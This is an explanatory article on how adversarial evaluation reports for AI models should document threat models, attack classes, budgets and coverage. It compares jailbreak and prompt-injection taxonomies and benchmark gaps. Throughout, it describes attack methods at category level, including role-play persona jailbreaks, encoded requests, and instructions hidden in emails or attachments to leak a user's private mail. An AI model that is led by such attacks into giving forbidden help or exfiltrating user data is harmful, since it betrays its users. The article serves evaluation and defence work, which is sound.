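# Adversarial evaluation reports for frontier AI models: how they show which attacks were tested

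## What must an adversarial evaluation report show?

An adversarial evaluation report describes what happened when testers tried to make an AI model, or the protections around it, fail. Most people in the field call this red teaming. Large AI developers publish some of their results in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe its capabilities, tests and protections. Government institutes, other companies and research groups also publish reports.

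Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Some are part of the model itself, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others are added around it, such as input and output filters or account monitoring. Two kinds of attack on safeguards come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user help the safeguards should have blocked. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, to make it act against its user's interests.

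A figure such as "2 per cent of attacks succeeded" is of little use to readers unless the report also shows which attacks were tried, who tried them, and how hard the attackers worked. Developers need these details to decide whether to release a model, and customers need them to choose one. Governments may want to make a minimum standard a condition of public purchasing, as FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, proposes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Other testers want to know what someone has already tried.

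### Capability, refusal and robustness

The same document often includes three different tests, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

One type of evaluation measures what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, calls this a "maximal capability evaluation". Testers look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability, and may retrain the model or give it extra tools to find it. Developers can use the result to judge whether the model needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards would withstand an attack.

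Another test measures whether the model refuses plainly stated harmful requests. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, launched an index that includes this refusal rate. The index also measures how often models answer harmless requests on the same themes, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

Artificial Analysis separately tests whether a model's refusals hold up against someone trying to get around them. The results can differ from those for single harmful requests. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but in the same report it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

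Which test matters most depends on the developer's argument for safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows for two arguments. A developer can use capability tests to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If the model has that ability, the developer has to show how well its safeguards withstand attack. At the time of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, FAR.AI complained in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities only without safeguards and Google only with them. Readers need both results, because a low score with safeguards on could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that it declined to give it.

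### From threat model to claim

A finding about robustness depends on a chain that runs from the threat model through the attack class, attack method, budget and result to the claim. If any link is missing or wrong, the developer can justify only a weaker claim.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could persuade an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files. Failed attempts to pick the lock would not show whether an employee could be persuaded.

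The report must also show that the testers were at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer worried about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its argument holds only if the red team is on average more competent than those novices, competitively resourced and well motivated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also proposes giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to compensate for the fact that a real attacker might put in much more effort than any red team.

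An attack class is a group of attacks that share an aim, a route into the system or a targeted defence. An attack method is the procedure testers use to produce attacks of that class. For example, "instructions hidden in incoming email" is a class. Testers could use a fixed list of two hundred emails written in advance, which is a static attack, or a program that rewrites each email based on the assistant's response, which is an adaptive attack. Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction in its records, separating the technique, such as a jailbreak, from the procedure, meaning the steps needed to reproduce the attack (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

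This distinction matters because a strong attack method does not make up for an untested class of attack. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. It succeeded more often than any existing approach on a collection of prompt injection scenarios, and far more often than the human red-teamers who had written attacks for the same scenarios. Yet *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that humans may find classes of attack the system did not consider. A report could therefore accurately describe the best automated attacker and still leave out most classes of attack.

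The wording of the testers' instructions is part of the method. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and its search procedure fixed, changed only the instructions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The researchers did not vary the examples separately from the rest of the instructions, so part of that gap may have another cause. They did deliberately vary the area of harm that the instructions named, which shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model.

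A report must also state the attack budget, because "no jailbreak found" could follow an afternoon's work or a year's. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker with its testers' toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain was $24. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one this way above $14,000. Without that dollar figure, readers could take the result to mean that no universal jailbreak exists, which nobody had tested. FAR.AI writes that the models "held against the specific attacks we ran".

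A result needs a rule for what counts as success and a judge, the person or model that applies the rule. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools among them used AI judges, with no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the scores were. A stricter judge can double the success rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that the observed rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of those four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

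A report can still make claims about systems that the testers did not test. Clymer and colleagues require that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those in deployment, that the test requests resemble real attackers' requests, and that the model behave under test as it will in use. These conditions are easy to miss. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without any safety filters. Its results therefore do not cover an open-weight model that a company sells with added filters. Claims can also become outdated, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* include a plan for regular reassessment, alongside a stated requirement that the safeguards have to meet.

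### The attack nobody tried

The statement "We red-teamed the model" doesn't specify who attacked the model or which attacks they tried. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions at all.

Readers cannot tell from the results which attacks were not tested. An overall success rate is an average over attempts, so each class of attack counts in proportion to its number of attempts. A class with no attempts has no effect on the rate, even if its attacks would work every time in the real world. A list of the vulnerabilities found omits both classes that testers attacked for a month without success and classes that nobody thought of. Kaur states the problem formally. If testers draw their inputs from one distribution and users' inputs come from another, a test that finds no harm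 limits the rate of harm only under the testers' distribution. Extending that limit to users requires a further assumption linking the two distributions, because the harm may be concentrated in inputs that the tests rarely include but users often send.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. Coverage means the share of a stated set of attack classes that testers tried, and how hard they tried each. The set has to come from a plan because it can't be derived from the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage an attack could do and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. A team that does this has a list of attack classes before testing starts and can mark the ones it skipped.

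A report can sensibly leave out some attacks. As the Microsoft team points out, a small model that cannot read text in a given encoding does not need testing against attacks written in it. If the report states such a reason, readers can judge it.

A published list of untested attack classes could help attackers decide where to look, so a developer can give different readers different versions of the report. The AI Security Institute suggests giving the full justification to relevant third parties and posting a public version, with redactions if necessary.

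### An example: an assistant that reads email

Suppose an email assistant can read a user's mailbox, summarise messages and send replies. The attacker is an outsider who wants to see the user's private messages but can only send the user email. The testers plant a private message in a trial mailbox. An attack succeeds if any text from that message reaches an address the testers control, which they can check in the mail log.

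| Attack class | Method | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the text of one email | Fixed set of emails, written in advance | 200 emails, one try each | 6 of 200 emails succeeded |
| Instructions in an attached document | Automated search that rewrites the document after each failure | 40 tasks, up to 50 versions each | 9 of 40 tasks succeeded |
| Instructions spread over several emails | Human experts who adapt as they go | 4 experts working separately, two days each | No expert succeeded |
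| Instructions inside an image | Not tested | None | None: the test version could not yet read images |

The table shows that, in the version tested, an outsider who could only send email obtained private text with 6 of 200 prepared emails. Using attachments, the outsider succeeded in 9 of 40 tasks, with up to 50 versions tried per task. Four experts with two days each found no attack that works across several emails. Of the four listed attack classes, only images had no testing.

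Successful attacks are the firmest evidence in the report, because one confirmed leak shows that a route exists. If the developer required that no outsider get private mail out within fifty tries, the assistant has failed, regardless of the results in the other rows.

Attacks through attachments succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time and attacks through email text 3 per cent, but the attachment attacks had up to fifty versions, revised after each failure, while each email had one try. The rates therefore don't show that attachments are more vulnerable, because the same search might do just as well on the text of an email.

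The experts' failure is weak evidence. Kaur counts a hundred emails from one expert as a single trial when each is shaped by the reply to the last, so this row contains four trials. If each two-day effort had a 50% chance of success, all four would still fail one time in sixteen.

A single overall success rate would be less informative than any of the rows. Fifteen successes in 244 trials is 6.1 per cent, but the 244 combines counts of emails, tasks and people. If the testers had written another 800 emails with the same 3 per cent success rate, the overall rate would have dropped to 3.7 per cent without the assistant being any safer.

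The table also doesn't cover users who try to jailbreak the assistant themselves, because the threat model excludes them. It supports no conclusion about images either way, but the image row gives a customer good reason to ask for another test before turning on image reading. If the developer had deleted that row, every number in the table would have stayed the same.

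## How are attacks on language models sorted into classes?

The testers in the email example sorted attacks by where the outsider hid the instructions. Another team could have sorted the same attacks by what the outsider wanted, such as reading private messages, sending false replies or making the assistant useless. That team's table would have had different rows and different gaps. Both lists would be sensible, but a reader who sees "three of four classes tested" needs to know how the testers chose those four classes.

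### What testers can sort by

Testers usually sort attacks along one or more of five axes. The first is the attacker's aim, which could be to get help the model is meant to refuse, obtain someone else's data, cause a harmful action or stop the system from working. The second is access, meaning what the attacker can see and change. Most attackers can only send a model text and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has white-box access, because they can also inspect its internal calculations. The third is the point of entry, which is the route into the system, such as the user's own message, a web page the model reads or its training data.

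Attacks also differ in the defence they have to get past. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts defences by where they act: on the input, in the model's standing instructions, in its training, during the generation of the answer, or on the finished output. An attack that disguises a dangerous word may get past an input filter that searches for that word, but the model can still interpret the request correctly and refuse it.

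The last axis is the stage at which the attack happens. One attacker might plant bad examples in the training data, while another might send prompts to the released model.

Every attack has a position on all five axes. Published schemes differ mainly in which axis they sort by first. Some start with a sixth axis, mechanism, which is how the attack works on the model.

### The main schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the broadest scheme, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Its index of attacks on generative AI is simpler, with four headings for the attacker's goals (availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises and misuse violations) and a fifth,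 supply chain attacks, for a route of attack.

The NIST scheme lists prompt injection under all four goals with the same identification number, so a developer who reports having tested "prompt injection" under that scheme has named a method but not a goal. The term's meaning also varies, so two reports could both list prompt injection as tested and have no attack in common. The NIST index has separate entries for prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, while many reports use "prompt injection" for the indirect form alone. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection.

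MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public database of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks by the step the attacker is taking. MITRE is a US nonprofit that does research for the government. The July 2026 release has 16 steps, called tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation and exfiltration (stealing data). Each tactic has a list of techniques for carrying it out, labelled by the type of system at risk and by whether the technique is feasible, demonstrated or realised. This arrangement suits an account of a whole operation, from the first look at a target to the damage, in which a jailbreak may be just one step.

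OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes lists of the main risks for language model applications and for agents, which are models that take actions using tools. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) call this type of scheme "risk-centric" because it sorts attacks by the harm that could follow. They think it works well for risk registers, audits and readers without technical training, but is too coarse for choosing test prompts. An encoded request and a request framed as role-play can fall under the same risk, even though a model may refuse one and comply with the other.

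Microsoft's red team uses a form with several fields instead of a tree of classes. For each attack, Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the actor (who may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions), the tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. Readers can later sort the records by any field, but the form has no fixed list of categories, so it doesn't show on its own what the team left untested.

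Xu and colleagues put mechanism first and divide jailbreaks into seven types:

- Logprob attacks use the model's output probabilities or other internal signals to guide a search.
- Shuffle attacks make small edits to the text, such as reordering it.
- LLM-based attacks use another language model to write and refine the prompts.
- Multi-round attacks steer the model over several turns of conversation.
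- Flaw attacks exploit a weakness of a particular model, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy attacks rely on persuasion or personas that people designed.
- Template attacks start from complete prompts and generate variants of them.

Xu and colleagues classify an attack that fits several types by its dominant mechanism. However, the types mix two criteria, what the target model receives ("multi-round") and who wrote it ("LLM-based"). The same prompt could change type if a person had written it instead of a machine.

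### How MLCommons built a taxonomy for testing

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, offers the clearest example of a classification that determines which tests to run, although it began without one. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, in October 2025, Goel and colleagues described three classes of attack on text models: templates, encodings and optimisation, in which a program searches for the most effective input. They allowed an attack to belong to more than one class and tested only templates and encodings.

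Version 0.5 introduced a measure called the resilience gap. Testers record the share of safe responses a model gives to a set of harmful requests in plain form, then apply jailbreaks to the same requests and record the share again. The gap is the first share minus the second. Across 39 text models, safe responses fell from 79.9 per cent to 60.1 per cent, a gap of 19.8 percentage points, and every model did worse under attack.

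The gap has the same weakness as any average over attacks, because it depends on which attacks are included. Goel and colleagues gave each tactic equal weight and found that two tactics lowered safety scores substantially, while the weakest had almost no effect. They concluded that the benchmark's results "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

In version 0.7, from February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues identified three faults in collections of prompts that testers assemble without a plan. Nobody can explain to an auditor why the collection includes some attacks and not others. Well-known styles such as role-play crowd out less visible ones. And two organisations that collect prompts under the same loose label may test different things, which makes their results hard to compare.

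Their remedy was to classify attacks by a single question: how does the attacker alter one prompt to get past the safeguards? The answer puts each attack in one of four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a part.
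- Composition and ordering relies on how the attacker arranges the pieces of the prompt.

The families divide into eight categories, which divide into 17 leaves, the smallest classes. Every attack must go into exactly one leaf. To make that possible, Maple and colleagues wrote one rule for each split in the tree and gave each leaf a definition, at least one real example and cues for what belongs there. When an attack seemed to fit two leaves, they first tightened the definitions. If that failed, they split or merged classes and re-sorted the whole collection.

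They compared their taxonomy with eight earlier frameworks on six requirements, such as having one leaf per attack and covering the major families. Their taxonomy met all six, and no earlier framework met more than three. Because they wrote the requirements themselves, the comparison shows that the taxonomy suits benchmark design but doesn't show that it is better for other purposes.

Version 0.7 contained no scores. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published the first results in October 2026 in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which applied the unchanged taxonomy to eight open-weight models and reported a resilience gap of 7.6 points. The researchers warn against reading the fall from 19.8 as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and automated judge had all changed. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. A shared taxonomy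 lets testers say what two tests covered, but to compare the scores they also need to keep the attacks and the rest of the procedure the same.

### One attack under each scheme

Suppose a user sends a chat assistant a single message telling it to play a character who has no rules, and then asks for help with a crime, and the assistant complies. Each classification scheme labels this attack differently.

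| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the attack goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | Goal, then method | Misuse violation: prompt injection |
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Step in an operation | A jailbreak technique, under the tactic it served, such as privilege escalation |
| OWASP list for language model applications | Risk | Prompt injection |
| Microsoft's ontology | Several separate fields | System: chat assistant. Actor: malicious user. Technique: jailbreak. Weakness: refusals that give way to role-play. Impact: harmful content |
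| *SoK* (Xu and colleagues) | Mechanism | Strategy-based if a person devised the prompt, LLM-based if another model did |
| MLCommons 0.5 (Goel and colleagues) | Technique, with overlaps | Template-based |
| MLCommons 0.7 (Maple and colleagues) | How the prompt is altered | Overt carriers: role-play and templates |

The labels lead to very different claims about coverage. A team that tried one attack from each of the eight MLCommons categories, each time seeking forbidden help, could report complete coverage at the category level. In the NIST index, all eight attacks would count as one entry, prompt injection as a misuse violation. A team working from the NIST index could test prompt injection for all four goals using only role-play.

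The MLCommons taxonomy covers none of the four classes in the email example, because Maple and colleagues exclude instructions that reach the model through outside material. They also exclude attacks that use several turns or several languages, tampering with training, and weaknesses in the surrounding computer systems.

Researchers also classify real attacks differently. PAIR is a published method in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another, and GPTFuzzer generates variants of existing jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues list PAIR under templates and GPTFuzzer under encodings, while Xu and colleagues list PAIR as LLM-based and GPTFuzzer as template-based. Goel and colleagues also list one attack, DSN, under both templates and optimisation. Readers can't tell from a class name alone which kind of attack was tested, so a report should also name the classification scheme and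 its version.

### Can a list be complete?

A list of attack classes can be complete if the classes are broad enough. For example, "attacks before release" and "attacks after release" together cover every attack, but a tester learns almost nothing from marking both as tested. Narrower classes give better guidance on what to test, but they make it more likely that some attack fits none of them. Vassilev and colleagues offer the NIST taxonomy as a starting point for a common vocabulary and do not intend it to be exhaustive.

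Maple and colleagues stopped adding classes when every attack they had collected fitted exactly one leaf, no leaf was a catch-all and every leaf had a real example. Their main sources were English-language publications and online collections from 2015 to 2025. The taxonomy therefore covers every attack in that collection, but it cannot include a leaf for a mechanism that nobody has documented, because each leaf must have a real example.

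A list of classes can be complete even when few attacks in each class were tested. The October 2026 benchmark included 12 attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Since each attack belongs to one leaf, the testers covered at most 12 of the 17 leaves. They then dropped the only attack in one category because their automated judge could not assess it reliably. The published results therefore cover seven categories and at most 11 leaves. The fraction covered also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. FAR.AI's testers work with 67 techniques, and one published taxonomy has 507 leaves.

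The argument for a fixed, shared list is that it makes results easier to compare and audit. When each developer picks its own attacks, a falling success rate could mean that the model is stronger or that the chosen attacks are weaker. A shared list takes that choice away from the developer, who has the most to gain from a good score. It also lets an auditor ask why a developer skipped a class, which the auditor can't do if nobody has written the classes down. Maple and colleagues want testers to explain why they included or excluded each attack and each harm in benchmarks meant to inform purchasing, release decisions or regulation.

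One objection is that new attacks appear between editions of a classification scheme. Several of the most effective jailbreaks of 2023 to 2025 circulated among practitioners before any indexed publication described them. The top level of a scheme can also change. Four of the 16 tactics in MITRE's ATLAS date from October 2023 or later. The newest, from October 2025, is lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one part of a system to another. MITRE notes in that entry that AI agents may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

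Maple and colleagues assign each attack to only one leaf, which prevents double counting but forced them to leave out prompts that mix several mechanisms with none clearly dominant. A real attacker has no reason to keep role-play and encoding separate. A model could resist each alone and still fail against both together, and a benchmark that tests one mechanism at a time would miss that failure.

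Developers can also train their models specifically to withstand the listed attacks. MLCommons tries to prevent this by keeping its attacks and altered prompts secret, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the attack chosen for a category is a strong example of it. They have to rely on reviewers with controlled access. By October 2026, a member organisation had reviewed the attack code.

Secrecy offers only partial protection, because a developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known style of jailbreak. Three of the eight models in the October 2026 benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have misread their answers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the models did recognise the jailbreaks, a good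 score on familiar jailbreaks is weak evidence of how a model will respond to unfamiliar ones.

The usual remedy is to keep a list with dated versions and also search for attacks outside it. NIST has issued editions dated 2023 and 2025, and Vassilev has asked for reports of new attacks and new terms for later editions. MITRE expands ATLAS with help from companies, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Maple and colleagues designed the MLCommons tree so that new leaves can be added without moving old attacks, which keeps earlier results readable. They also include an attack from outside their literature search if it gets substantial press coverage, spreads quickly among practitioners or interests standards bodies.

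Even a versioned list can only include attacks that someone has already found. MLCommons only implements known attacks, so new ones have to come from human experts who are free to try anything or from automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

Testers who run a fixed list of attacks and also search for new ones should report the two results separately. The fixed list gives a rate that others can compare, and adding the search results would spoil the comparison. The next version of the list can include any new route the search finds. If the search finds nothing, readers will want to know what the testers tried, so testers can record every failed attempt under its class on the list, with a separate entry for attempts that fit no class.

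## How is coverage counted, and how much do public benchmarks cover?

Any coverage figure depends on the set of attack classes it is measured against. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found that three major public benchmarks (shared test sets that researchers use to compare models) together cover at most 25 per cent of the combinations of target and technique open to an attacker. By another count in the same paper, the figure is about 80 per cent.

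### From 932 papers to 507 leaves

Iyer and colleagues started with 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026, all from the preprint site arXiv. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each paper and list the attacks it described. They included only attacks on a model in use, which excluded poisoned training data and similar methods. Gemini returned 6,366 mentions, which the researchers merged into 2,521 distinct groups.

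The merging was necessary because researchers use different names for the same attack. GCG, a program that searches for strings of odd-looking characters that make a model comply, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, had 11 names. A team that lists GCG under three of its names appears to have tried three attacks, and a reader looking for gaps may think an attack is missing when the testers called it something else. Prompt injection has the same problem. In *PIAtlas* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of such attacks and found that none used a standard set of categories.

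Iyer and colleagues then built a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Of these, 106 contain no attack from any of the papers. The researchers added them from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. MLCommons requires a real example for every leaf. Adding hypothetical attacks helps testers look ahead, but it makes a fifth of the leaves depend on what the researchers happened to think of.

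The leaf counts are approximate. Gemini did almost all the sorting, and human reviewers accepted 92 per cent of 200 sampled decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 attacks and put about 80 per cent of them in the same place as Gemini in the matrix described below. In 13 papers that an expert read by hand, Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks, and the nine it missed were all lesser known.

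Another weakness is the choice of papers, which came from a database kept by Promptfoo. Promptfoo makes tools for testing language models and doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey and found only eight. The taxonomy still included the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the database had cited them.

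### Four targets and six techniques

To see which attacks the benchmarks test, Iyer and colleagues placed the leaves in a matrix with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique.

The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist software engineers use to identify threats. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Iyer and colleagues dropped spoofing and repudiation because they thought neither applied to attacks on a model in use. Tampering became "safety and alignment bypass", elevation of privilege became "system and tool hijacking", information disclosure became "information exfiltration", and denial of service became "service disruption". Dropping spoofing is debatable, since one of the six classes in *PIAtlas* is injected text that imitates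 a trusted source.

Each column stands for the defence that an attack gets past:

- Instructional attacks get past the model's ranking of whose instructions come first.
- Persuasion gets past the training that teaches a model to refuse.
- Obfuscation gets past filters on the input.
- Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to get past protections designed for text.
- Indirect injection gets past the boundary between instructions and outside data.
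- Attacks on model internals interfere with how the model computes its answer, or exploit what that process reveals.

A tester classifies an attack by what the attacker wants and which defence fails. For example, if a user gets forbidden help by asking the model to play a character, the attack is a safety bypass by persuasion. The first two rows also differ in what the model has to do for the attack to succeed. The attack is a safety bypass if the model only has to write something harmful, such as malware, and hijacking if it has to take an action, such as running the malware.

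The table shows the number of leaves in each cell and whether any of the three main benchmarks covers it.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 (partly) | 108 (covered) | 125 (covered) | 53 (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (covered) | 0 |
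| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (covered) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The cells are so broad that all three classes the testers tried in the email example would fall in the same cell, information exfiltration by indirect injection.

### What the benchmarks cover

The three main benchmarks are HarmBench, which runs 18 attack methods to get harmful answers, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents. The researchers placed them in the matrix by reading their documentation, so Gemini's sorting errors have little effect on this step. They counted a cell as covered if a benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if a benchmark had one to four methods for it.

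HarmBench covers two cells in the top row and partly covers two more. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, indirect injection for hijacking and indirect injection for exfiltration. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no overlapping cells, but in their own mapping only HarmBench has no overlap with the others.

Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, four fully and two partly. Including three more jailbreak benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) didn't increase the count. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption or model internals. They score the content of the model's answers, so they would miss an attack that makes a model use 46 times as many tokens but still answer correctly.

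These results are limited to six benchmarks, all from 2023 or 2024. Developers' private test suites, which Iyer and colleagues couldn't see, may cover more. The researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and could benefit from evidence that existing tests leave gaps. They have published their taxonomy and mappings, so others can check the work.

### Why the same tests cover 25 or 81 per cent

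The six covered cells are 25 per cent of the matrix, but they contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or 81 per cent. Without the two partly covered cells, the figures fall to 17 per cent of cells and 55 per cent of leaves.

The cell count is the number of combinations of target and technique that have any public testing. It gives the same weight to safety bypass by obfuscation, which has 125 leaves, as to service disruption by obfuscation, which has one. It can also change if someone merges or splits columns.

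The leaf-weighted figure measures the share of catalogued attacks in cells with some testing. It is high because attack researchers and benchmark designers have both concentrated on jailbreaks. Three quarters of all leaves are in the top row.

Neither figure shows how thoroughly a benchmark tests a cell. The leaf-weighted figure counts all 364 leaves in HarmBench's four cells as covered, but Iyer and colleagues matched each of its 18 methods to one leaf, so HarmBench tests at most about 5 per cent of them. The leaf counts also have gaps. The taxonomy has no leaves in the cell for data theft by indirect injection, although two benchmarks test it.

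Neither figure measures risk, which depends on how likely attackers are to try something, how often it would work and how much harm it would do. Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count because a company facing attacks that run up its computing bills gains nothing from extensive jailbreak tests. This is a good argument against weighting by leaves, but it doesn't justify giving every cell equal weight.

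A threat model would rule out some cells. If a chatbot handles only text, has no tools, reads no outside documents and gives users no access to its internals, the hijacking row and the last three columns don't apply. HarmBench covers or partly covers three of the remaining nine cells, so public coverage for this chatbot is 33 per cent. For the email assistant, if the only threat is an outsider stealing messages through the text of emails, one cell remains and public coverage is 100 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how secure the assistant is.

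The taxonomy's level of detail can change the percentage even more. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used the *PIAtlas* taxonomy, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and tested one fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. The injection's successes covered three of six classes (50 per cent), five of 34 techniques (15 per cent) and five of 132 sub-techniques (4 per cent).

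Audits with other attack lists have also found gaps. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six *PIAtlas* classes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by seven system layers and four lengths of delay between planting an attack and its effect. It reports that no benchmark covers attacks planted in one session that take effect in a later one. *MechAudit-40* (2026) lists 40 mechanisms and notes that each existing benchmark tests only some threats. These audits support the conclusion that public tests have large gaps, but their percentages can't be compared because they use different lists.

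### Searching for variety

An automated attacker optimised only for success tends to repeat whatever works. Damianakis and Psounis tested one, Climbing the Hill, that broke 84 per cent of AgentDojo scenarios, more than any of the other attackers they tested. But over 99 per cent of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

One remedy is to require the search to fill a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to red teaming, with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far. At each step, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it for another, favouring cells with weak prompts. A judge compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current one, and the search keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful response. After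 2,000 steps against Llama 2, a 2023 model, about 92 of the 100 prompts worked. Later methods such as *RainbowPlus* (2025) build on this one.

A full grid can overstate how varied the prompts are. Samvelyan and colleagues assign each prompt to a cell before the model writes it, and they don't use a classifier to check that a prompt in the "role play" column uses role play.

Testers can also require a search to meet a minimum level of coverage. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for weaknesses in six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. They found 47 weaknesses across all six categories with this requirement, and 44 in only two categories without it.

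Searching widely can lower the success rate of attacks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests agents with two components, one that looks for new weaknesses and one that develops promising leads. Each distinct combination of harm, method and place of injection counts as one weakness. The exploring component alone found 81 weaknesses, and 40 per cent of its attacks succeeded. The developing component alone found only 24, but 45.5 per cent of its attacks succeeded. With both components, the system found 96 weaknesses and 52.4 per cent of its attacks succeeded, so combining the two approaches can improve both coverage and success rate.

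He and colleagues also used two measures of how evenly the weaknesses were spread across classes, because a count of classes doesn't show whether most weaknesses fall into one. For example, if 100 weaknesses fall into four classes, the count is four out of four whether each class has 25 or one class has 97 and the others have one each. The first measure, normalised Shannon entropy, is −Σ p ln p / ln K, where p is each class's share of the weaknesses and K is the number of classes. It is 1 for the even split and about 0.12 for the uneven one. The second, the Gini-Simpson index, is the chance that two weaknesses picked at random belong to different classes. It is 0.75 for the even split and 0.06 for the uneven one.

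These measures of variety usually count a class only if an attack in it succeeded, so testers get lower coverage against a more secure model. AutoPI, built by Damianakis and Psounis, has a language model write an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques and then rework the ones that fail. Its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, where it succeeded in six of 97 scenarios. AutoPI could run the same sweep against both models, so most of the difference comes from how well they resisted, although the researchers also applied a stricter labelling rule to Haiku. A report therefore needs separate numbers for the classes testers tried and the classes in which they succeeded.

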